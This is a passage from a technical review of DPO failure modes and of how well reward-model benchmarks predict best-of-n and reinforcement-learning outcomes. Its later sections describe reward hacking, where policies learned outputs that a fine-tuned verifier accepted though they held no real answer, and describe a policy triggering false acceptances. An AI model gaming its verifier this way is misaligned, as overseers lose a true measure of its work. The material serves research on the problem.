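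The harm depends on where in the response the 10 nats were lost. Any particular 300-token answer already has a tiny probability, so losing it moves almost no probability by itself. If the loss is spread evenly, each token becomes about 3% less likely, and the policy may still write something very similar. If the loss all falls on one token, the policy will almost never write that token in that place, and the rest of the text may be quite different.

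Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate the problem with just three possible responses. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.4, and B and C 0.3 each. The only training pair prefers B to A. Here are two policies that could result, with made-up numbers:

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
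| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second policy | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

B is four times as likely as A under both policies, so they have the same DPO loss (0.172 at $\beta = 1$). But the second policy usually gives C, which nobody compared with any other answer, and it has moved two and a half times as far from the reference model as the first. In PPO with a KL penalty, the rise of C would affect the penalty, because PPO computes it on the policy's own samples. The DPO loss does not include C's probability, so the training log would look equally good for both policies even if C were the *Middlemarch* answer with the forged letter.

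Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give a starker example, in which the reference model never produces the third response. The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, provided the preferred response keeps some probability. This holds even if the policy gives most of the remaining probability to the third response. The exact KL-regularised solution would keep the third response's probability at zero, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor. Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO is unsuitable when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. Real language models give every string some probability, but a response can be so rare under the reference model that no preference dataset is likely to include it.

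The implicit reward can't warn a developer about such drift, even if the developer computes it on fresh samples. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

which follows directly from the definitions. It grows with every move away from the reference model, good or bad. In the table above, the second policy has the higher average implicit reward on its own outputs.

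On samples from the reference model, the average is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative as soon as the policy has changed. So if the reference model wrote both responses in each pair, the average log-probability over all such responses has to fall. The preferred ones can gain only if the rejected ones lose more than the preferred ones gain. (This holds for fresh pairs. A policy can memorise a small training set and escape it there.)

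Overoptimisation is therefore harder to spot under DPO than under best-of-n or PPO, where one can plot a separate proxy reward against the gold reward. But Im and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and others as evidence that DPO-type methods still overoptimise their implicit reward, which limits how much the policy's outputs improve.

### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several groups had noticed that preferred responses lose probability during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement and investigated where the probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

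Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The probabilities below are averages at the point of the largest drop:

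| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

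The last row is harmless because the model switched to a different spelling or added a space. In the other rows, training on two answers with similar meanings moved some of the probability to the opposite answer.

A simplified version of their theory explains how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of an internal vector, which represents the text so far, with a stored vector for that token. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose that the vectors have only one dimension, which measures how negative a word is, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at $-2$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $-1$, so training makes the internal state less negative. After one unit of movement:

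| Token | Position | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 85% | −2 | 24% |
| Never | 3 | 10% | −3 | 1% |
| Yes | −2 | 5% | +2 | 75% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has overtaken both. In real models, token vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them too. But Razin and colleagues prove that the same inner products govern the general one-token case, assuming very small training steps and internal vectors that training can adjust freely. The preferred token loses more probability when its vector is similar to the rejected token's, and the tokens whose vectors best match the difference between the two gain the most.

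For longer responses, the internal vectors along the way matter too. Write $H_w$ for the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred response and $H_l$ for the corresponding sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair by

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset. To test it, they ranked pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset by this score, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each subset. The higher the score, the more log-probability the preferred responses lost. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

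Their most worrying result comes from safety training. They used DPO to try to make two chat models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a public test set, and a judge model labelled refusals as preferred. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a general reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

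For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, which is much like training the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The data came from the model's own outputs, so a mismatch between the data and the initial policy can't explain the result. But most pairs contained no compliant answer whose probability the loss could lower. Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained separately on pairs of two compliant answers.

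Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss, which directly rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

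This task was narrow, and it was clear which direction of change was wrong. DPO has improved many general-purpose chat models, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in such models. They leave open how to predict whether a given dataset will cause benign or harmful displacement.

### The implicit reward under distribution shift

A developer can use the implicit reward to score new responses, just like the output of any reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared it with explicit reward models trained on the same pairs. They used three base models and three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, conversations from Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences between chat responses. They tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other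 datasets. Averaging over the nine combinations gives:

| | Held-out pairs, same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model are equally accurate on familiar data, but the implicit reward is about 3 points less accurate on unfamiliar data. The explicit model is ahead in over 90% of the out-of-distribution experiments, though the gap is small compared with the 10 points of accuracy that explicit models themselves lose on unfamiliar data. Part of that 10-point drop may come from differences in label noise between the datasets.

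The other datasets change both prompts and responses. To isolate the effect of new responses, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and had Llama-3-8B answer prompts from the same dataset before and after several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one, so new responses alone can produce the gap.

There are exceptions. With Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena data, the implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit reward model on UltraFeedback and on another chat dataset, and it scored higher on the first RewardBench (60.1 against 56.3). With models trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model scored higher on that benchmark (69.4 against 63.8). Which kind of reward scores higher therefore depends on the training data.

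The implicit reward measures the change from the reference model, not the final probability, so it can rank a pair correctly even when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, training raised the preferred response's log-probability by 20 nats relative to the rejected one's. If the rejected response had been 40 nats ahead under the reference model, it would still be 20 nats ahead after training, although the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Razin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Chen and others, which found that DPO can fail to correct such rankings. Likelihood displacement is a different failure that can occur even when the policy ranks the two responses correctly.

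### Normalised rewards

Im and colleagues provide more recent measurements, along with a remedy. They attribute displacement to the missing $Z(x)$ term. Since a language model's probabilities always sum to one, any fall in the total probability of the two training responses must raise something else. Their method, N-DPO, penalises changes in that total:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

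The bar denotes a response's average probability per token (the geometric mean), which is used because the raw probabilities of long responses are too small to handle. The main loss also uses length-normalised probabilities. In the example with A, B and C, where each answer can be a single token, the penalty is zero for the first policy and $1.06\lambda$ for the second. With long responses the penalty is only a heuristic, because two per-token averages can add up to more than 1, so keeping their sum constant doesn't conserve probability.

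They trained several models on UltraFeedback and measured the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses and the score corrects for length. They also measured the average change on seven common-sense and knowledge tests, and the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and two datasets not used in training.

| Policy and method | Win rate | Change on general tests | Accuracy, UltraFeedback | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
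|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 | 74.7% | 59.6% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.0 | 77.2% | 58.7% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO with SFT term | 4.1% | +0.5 | 37.7% | 46.9% | 32.0% |
| OLMo-7B, DPO | 9.0% | −1.6 | 71.1% | 53.3% | 64.1% |
| OLMo-7B, N-DPO | 9.9% | +0.7 | 73.3% | 54.6% | 64.3% |
| OLMo-7B, DPO with SFT term | 2.7% | −4.9 | 59.1% | 51.9% | 66.2% |

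(The published accuracies for Mistral-7B with N-DPO seem to be in the wrong columns, since the first of them equals that policy's win rate on another benchmark. The table omits Mistral for that reason.)

Ordinary DPO still loses much of its implicit-reward accuracy on unfamiliar data, and on HH-RLHF the OLMo policy is barely better than guessing. N-DPO helps on familiar pairs but does little on HH-RLHF. Drift also appears as changes in general test scores. Nothing in UltraFeedback should make Llama worse at common-sense questions, yet ordinary DPO lowered its score on one such test by 9.6 points while raising its score on a broad knowledge test by 4.7 points.

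The figures in the table show that N-DPO improved Llama's AlpacaEval 2 scores by 15% in relative terms, less than the "more than 20%" given in the abstract. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the penalty. When Im and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the length normalisation, the win rate fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. The N-DPO scores in that test differ from those in the main comparison (29.4% against 25.0% for Llama), so the two sets of results can't be combined to answer this.

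The SFT term, which had fixed refusal training in Razin and colleagues' experiment, did badly here. Llama's implicit reward became less accurate than guessing. But the appendix reports a 93.5% win rate for this method on the older AlpacaEval, compared with 76.4% in the main results, so tuning probably matters a great deal.

Im and colleagues also looked at which tokens lose probability. For most of Llama's tokens, DPO changed the log-probability by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10 nats. Their summary statistics for the other two models imply that about 5% of tokens in Mistral and 2% in OLMo account for roughly two-thirds of the net fall. Many of these tokens are line breaks, punctuation or fragments of words. This may be why a policy can improve while its preferred responses lose probability, since changing a line break rarely makes an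 answer worse.

N-DPO clearly reduced displacement for Llama. For the other two models, the average log-probability change per token was more negative with N-DPO than with DPO ($-0.48$ against $-0.30$ for Mistral, and $-0.38$ against $-0.16$ for OLMo). The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times as high, which may explain the difference.

### Fresh samples and the judge who labels them

Online DPO adds the missing responses by sampling new pairs from the current policy, having a judge label them, training on them, and repeating. If the policy has drifted to giving response C 75% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one of two new samples is C. If the judge then prefers B to C, the loss pushes down the probability of C, which the loss on the original pair never did.

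But the judge has to rate C as worse. A reward model that overrates the forged letter will prefer it whenever it is sampled, and online DPO will then make it more common. Labelling fresh samples therefore requires a reward signal that stays accurate as the policy changes, a requirement DPO seemed to avoid.

To measure how much the judge matters, Lin and colleagues first trained a Gemma-2B chat model with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. In each later round, the policy wrote eight responses to every prompt in a new set, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair. The preferred response is thus a best-of-8 winner, and this selection favours responses that the reward model overrates.

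| Source of the scores | Initial policy | After DPO on stored pairs | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4. Fresh samples raised the win rate with either reward signal, but the gain was almost four times as large with the explicit reward model. Both reward signals came from the same stored preferences, so the difference reflects how well each generalised to new prompts and responses. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round.

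A poor choice of labels can cancel the benefit of fresh samples. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images. The model wrote 32 responses per prompt, and they built preference pairs from these in two ways. One method used only the outcome, and the other used a checklist of essential and additional points written for each question, which a judge model marked one by one. Under the checklist method, a preferred response had to satisfy nearly all the essential points.

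| Policy | Diagrams (AI2D) | Charts (ChartQA) | Multi-step reasoning (M3CoT) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by outcome | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by checklist | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

The policy, the prompts and the training recipe were the same, so the seven-point difference comes from the choice of pairs. The experiment doesn't show why outcome labels did harm. The labels may have rewarded right answers reached by faulty reasoning, or produced pairs with too little contrast, and nobody measured displacement in this comparison.

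Repeated sampling mattered as well. In a larger experiment on the company's own benchmark, Yu and colleagues split the prompts into three parts and updated the policy after each one. This scored 61.0, compared with 59.3 for training in a single stage. Single-stage training didn't improve on the model's score of 59.5 before DPO, but the trained policies had the harder task of answering concisely. When Yu and colleagues just instructed the original model to be concise, its score dropped to 52.4.

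Zeng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is needed to get the most out of a language model, partly because it trains on fresh samples. They reproduce an earlier comparison on HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's answers 42% of the time and the DPO policy's 30%, with 28% ties. PPO also had an explicit reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the samples. Lin and colleagues' results suggest the reward model could account for a substantial part of PPO's advantage.

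### When stored pairs are enough

The examples with a free third response also indicate what the data would need to contain for DPO to reach the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the dataset compares A with B and B with C, and records exactly how often people prefer each. The DPO loss is lowest when the gaps between implicit rewards match the gaps between true rewards, so the two comparisons fix all three implicit rewards up to a common constant. If there are no other responses, the constant is fixed because the probabilities must sum to one, and the result is exactly the KL-regularised optimum, without any fresh samples. If there is a fourth response that appears in no comparison, the data no longer determine the constant.

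Razin and colleagues list several papers that prove guarantees for DPO or its variants when the preference data have sufficient coverage. No real dataset compares all possible responses to a prompt, and most contain only one pair per prompt. A language model has to generalise from these responses to similar ones, so in practice the data need to include the kinds of response that the trained policy will produce.

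Offline DPO often works well enough under these conditions. In Im and colleagues' study, one pass over UltraFeedback, which consists of other models' responses, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of all three policies: Mistral from 18.2% to 23.7%, Llama from 18.8% to 21.7% and OLMo from 4.5% to 9.0%. Lin and colleagues found that implicit and explicit rewards are equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, which also supports this.

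Stored responses can even work better than fresh ones. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues also trained the policy on human-labelled answers from various other models. The preferred responses gained probability, and refusal rates did not collapse, whereas they had when the policy trained on its own samples. The other models' answers included clear examples of both refusal and compliance, whereas the policy's own samples were mostly refusals. The human-labelled dataset contained the harmful responses that the policy might drift towards and marked them as worse. The two datasets also had different labels and labellers, so the wider range of answers may not be the only reason for the improvement.

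If the stored responses are very unlike the policy's own, a developer can move the policy towards the data before starting DPO. Yu and colleagues tried this with pairs that other researchers had collected for a different family of models. When they ran DPO on the pairs directly, training was slow and unstable. Fine-tuning the policy on the preferred responses first, and using the result as the reference model, led to a lower final loss and a more accurate implicit reward. Both are measures of training, and they don't show whether the resulting policy gave better answers. Fine-tuning also discards some of the original policy's behaviour, so it is a poor choice when that policy already writes better responses than those in the dataset.

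## Do benchmark scores predict results under best-of-n and reinforcement learning?

Scores on a static benchmark predict fairly well which reward models will be best at choosing among 16 responses, but they are much less predictive of results under reinforcement learning. Reward models with quite different scores have trained almost equally good policies, and some of the highest scorers have trained poor ones. The most direct evidence comes from RewardBench 2, which tested its benchmark against both uses.

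### The design of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. They checked that none of the prompts appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models, because the benchmark might otherwise predict results on those tests simply by sharing their questions.

Most items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a reward model gets the item right only if it scores the correct response highest. Random guessing gets 25%. A reward model that gets 90% of the individual comparisons right would get between 70% and 90% of the items right, depending on how its mistakes are spread across items. So the new format accounts for some of the 20-point drop from the first RewardBench.

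| Domain | Items | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a harmful request that the other responses fulfil |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked and not a similar one |
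| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally valid answers |

The Ties items include questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on them if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps among the valid answers. Without the second condition, a policy might gain more from switching "green" to "red" than from correcting a mistake. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a Ties item has almost five times the weight of a Focus item.

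Twenty language models wrote all but a few of the responses, and people wrote the rest. The Factuality responses include both errors that models made on their own and errors that Malik and colleagues told them to insert. Reward models detected the inserted errors more easily, so the caution about PRMBench's inserted errors applies here too.

*RewardEval*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, has the same abstract as the RewardBench 2 paper except for the benchmark's name. It is almost certainly the same study, so it doesn't count as a replication.

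### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

For the best-of-n test, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a chat model that Ai2 had fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B but not yet trained on preferences. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it rated highest, and the average quality of its selections was its downstream score.

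This downstream score correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so a linear fit explains about three-quarters of its variation. Factuality was the most predictive domain. The Maths domain predicted maths and coding results particularly well, while Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires those skills.

We would expect a strong correlation here because the two tasks are so similar. In both, the reward model chooses among a few finished responses from ordinary language models. Selection with $n = 16$ also moves the output distribution by at most 1.84 nats. We can't infer from this result how well the benchmark would predict best-of-1,000, where rare errors matter far more.

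The correlation also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger policies but rejected them because so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. With those policies, even the downstream tests stopped correlating with one another. The benchmark is therefore probably less informative than the 0.87 correlation suggests when responses are selected from a strong policy on fairly easy tasks.

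### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues then used PPO to train the same initial policy against 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tests. The initial policy averaged 54.1. Ai2 had also trained that policy with DPO, on the same preference data as most of the reward models, and this version averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
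|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with Tulu preference data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, deliberately spoiled with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with only Skywork preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

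In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the trained policies' scores differ by only 1.2. Two of these nine reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. This gap of 0.8 between apparently identical recipes suggests that much of the 1.2-point range is noise. The levelling off may also have little to do with the reward models. All nine policies ended up close to the DPO version, so the initial policy, the preference data or the tests could be limiting the scores.

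The benchmark did identify the spoiled reward models, which all trained worse policies than the nine good ones. Including them can make the overall correlation look more useful than it is. Across all 17 runs, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and the PPO average. This falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, whose score of 6.1 is far below random guessing. Excluding the same model lowers the best-of-16 correlation only from 0.92 to 0.87.

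RewardBench 2 isn't unusual in this respect. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with the first RewardBench, RM-Bench and Preference Proxy Evaluations.

### Why might a shared lineage matter?

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections in best-of-16. But PPO against them raised the policy's average by only about 1.5 points, compared with 6 points for the nine reward models developed from the same model as the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the mismatch in lineage between the three reward models and the policy.

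In the closest comparisons, Tulu-based reward models led to higher policy averages than Llama-based ones. Among reward models trained for one epoch on both preference datasets with the same learning rate, the Tulu-based one led to a policy average of 60.4, and the two Llama-based ones led to 54.5 and 55.8. With Tulu data alone, the averages were 59.5 and 60.3 for Tulu-based reward models and 56.4 for a Llama-based one.

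"Lineage" is used narrowly here, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues left out less closely related models such as Qwen because PPO is hard to implement when the reward model and policy split text into different tokens.

One possible explanation is that reward models favour text that resembles their own base model's. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and found a slight preference of this kind. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward a Tulu policy for sounding like Llama.

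The Llama-based reward models are less likely to have misjudged the initial policy's responses, because they were the best of the 17 at selecting among them. The problem more likely began as the policy changed, or came from the way PPO uses the scores. Unlike best-of-n, PPO is sensitive to the scale and variance of the scores. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with the KL coefficient cut from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained, but this modest change doesn't rule out a problem of scale.

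The missing experiment is to also train a Llama policy against both kinds of reward model. If the Llama-based reward models then did better, the cause would be the match between policy and reward model. If they again did worse, they would simply be poor reward signals for PPO.

Some evidence from other reward models suggests that a policy can improve without sharing its reward model's lineage. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against public reward models from several families. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 50.0 with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which also comes from Llama 3.1. It rose to between 48.6 and 51.7 with two InternLM reward models and Skywork's 27-billion-parameter one, which comes from Google's Gemma 2. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the Llama-based reward model lowered the score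 from 42.3 to 39.8, while the smaller InternLM one raised it to 45.3. These reward models also differ in size and data, so the results could still hide a small benefit from shared lineage.

Training data had a smaller effect in the RewardBench 2 study. With the same base model and settings, training only on Skywork data gave a policy average of 58.5, 1 to 2 points below the results with only Tulu data. Malik and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts. But the datasets also differ in their responses and labels, so the prompts may not be the cause. Malik and colleagues advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own models, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

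### Other comparisons of scores and trained policies

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already found this levelling off when it compared four reward models using an older policy, Tulu 2 13B. The reward models differed in size and in training data, which was either UltraFeedback or a larger mixture of datasets. Before PPO, the policy scored 46.0 on GSM8K and averaged 56.8 across all tests.

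| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

When Ivison and colleagues trained policies with PPO using four reward models, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average score. Only the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model produced a better policy than the smallest reward model did, mostly because of GSM8K. All four policies gained about 5 to 6 points over the initial policy, so PPO worked, but the choice of reward model made little difference. Preference data mattered much more. When they trained the policy with DPO on 14 datasets, its average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

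They also found that a reward model's usefulness depended on the prompts used for PPO. With prompts from the GSM8K training set, the larger reward models helped the policy score up to 62% on the GSM8K test. The smallest reward model produced a worse policy with these prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, the kind it had been trained on.

Later studies found larger differences between reward models, but benchmark scores didn't reliably predict them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. The 72-billion-parameter model gave the best Arena-Hard results after correction for style. Training with the 7-billion-parameter model led the policy to write longer answers. RewardBench scores generally tracked reward model quality, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy.

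*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It compares two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on RewardBench 2, HelpSteer3 and a human-preference test. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

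Lai and colleagues suspect that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason. On HelpSteer3, its reasoning failed to match a reference explanation in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. A single pair of runs can't show that faulty reasoning caused the collapse, but it does show that reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores can produce very different policies.

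### Verifiers for questions with known answers

Maths problems allow a cleaner test because they have known answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier compares the policy's final answer with the reference answer and rewards a match. The same answer can be written in different ways, such as 45° and π/4. Verifiers that use fixed rules often miss such equivalences, so some developers use a language model as the verifier.

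In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on stored answers and then as training rewards. For the first test, they collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label them. On answers by a strong reasoning model, the rule-based verifiers had precision above 99%, so almost everything they accepted was correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, fell as low as 78%.

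For training, they combined the rules with a model-based verifier that rechecked every answer the rules had rejected. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on problems from the DeepScaleR dataset using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question.

| Verifier added to the rules | Precision on rejected answers | Recall on rejected answers | Best average on six maths tests | AIME 2024 |
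|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| General 1.5B reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to verify | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | – | 21.7 |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier more accurate on the static test but worse as a training reward. After about 450 training steps, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted even though they contained no real answer. The 55.6 in the table is from the best checkpoint of a run that later collapsed.

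The fine-tuned verifier also did badly on other training data. On problems from the Skywork-OR1 maths dataset, training with it gave a best average of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rules alone. On general science questions, training with it took the policy from 36.4% to 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, while training with the rules alone raised the score to 41.4%.

Higher static accuracy wasn't harmful in itself, since the two most accurate verifiers in the table both worked well in training. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. But the static test did not show which verifier would fail. On DeepScaleR answers, the rules had 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall when combined with the general model, and 98.3% and 97.3% when combined with the fine-tuned version.

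A good training run doesn't prove that a verifier is safe from exploitation. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested each verifier on answers they had written to be empty or misleading. The general verifier accepted many of them, even though the policy trained against it had never exploited this weakness. The researchers suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find it.

Several studies from 2026 help explain when static accuracy is informative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a verifier by

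$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In this analysis, training improves the policy if $J$ is positive, and errors mostly slow it down. If $J$ is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and may do harm.

But $J$ can change as the policy changes. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so $J = 0.90$, and 1% of wrong answers have a feature that makes the verifier accept them every time. If the policy learns to put that feature in all its wrong answers, the verifier accepts all of them and $J$ falls to $-0.05$, but the static test would still give 0.90.

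*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines such systematic errors. If the policy can easily learn to trigger a false acceptance, progress often levels off. If doing so also conflicts with solving the task, the policy can lose abilities it already had and collapse. Wrongly rejecting correct answers can be less serious, because the policy may learn to phrase its answers in a way the verifier accepts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter policy, with an exact verifier that scored every response but did not supply the reward. In every replication run, training on a verifier that erred by being too generous led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one.

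A large difference in static accuracy can still predict results under reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two language models as verifiers of medical and scientific answers. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, and the stronger one on 92%. With the weaker verifier, the policy's score on HealthBench, an independent medical test, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger verifier, the score was still rising at the end of training. The comparison involves only two verifiers.

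### Choosing among the top few

Most developers aren't choosing between a good reward model and one trained on flipped preferences. They are choosing among a few near the top of a leaderboard, where a high overall correlation is much less useful. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, a correlation $r$ across all models becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

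within a shortlist, where $u$ is the spread of benchmark scores in the shortlist divided by the spread among all models.

With $r = 0.87$ and a shortlist one-fifth as spread out as the full set, $r'$ is 0.33. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula that linked correlation to accuracy for independent noise also applies here. The model with the higher benchmark score is then better in 84% of random pairs from the full set, but in only 61% of pairs from the shortlist.

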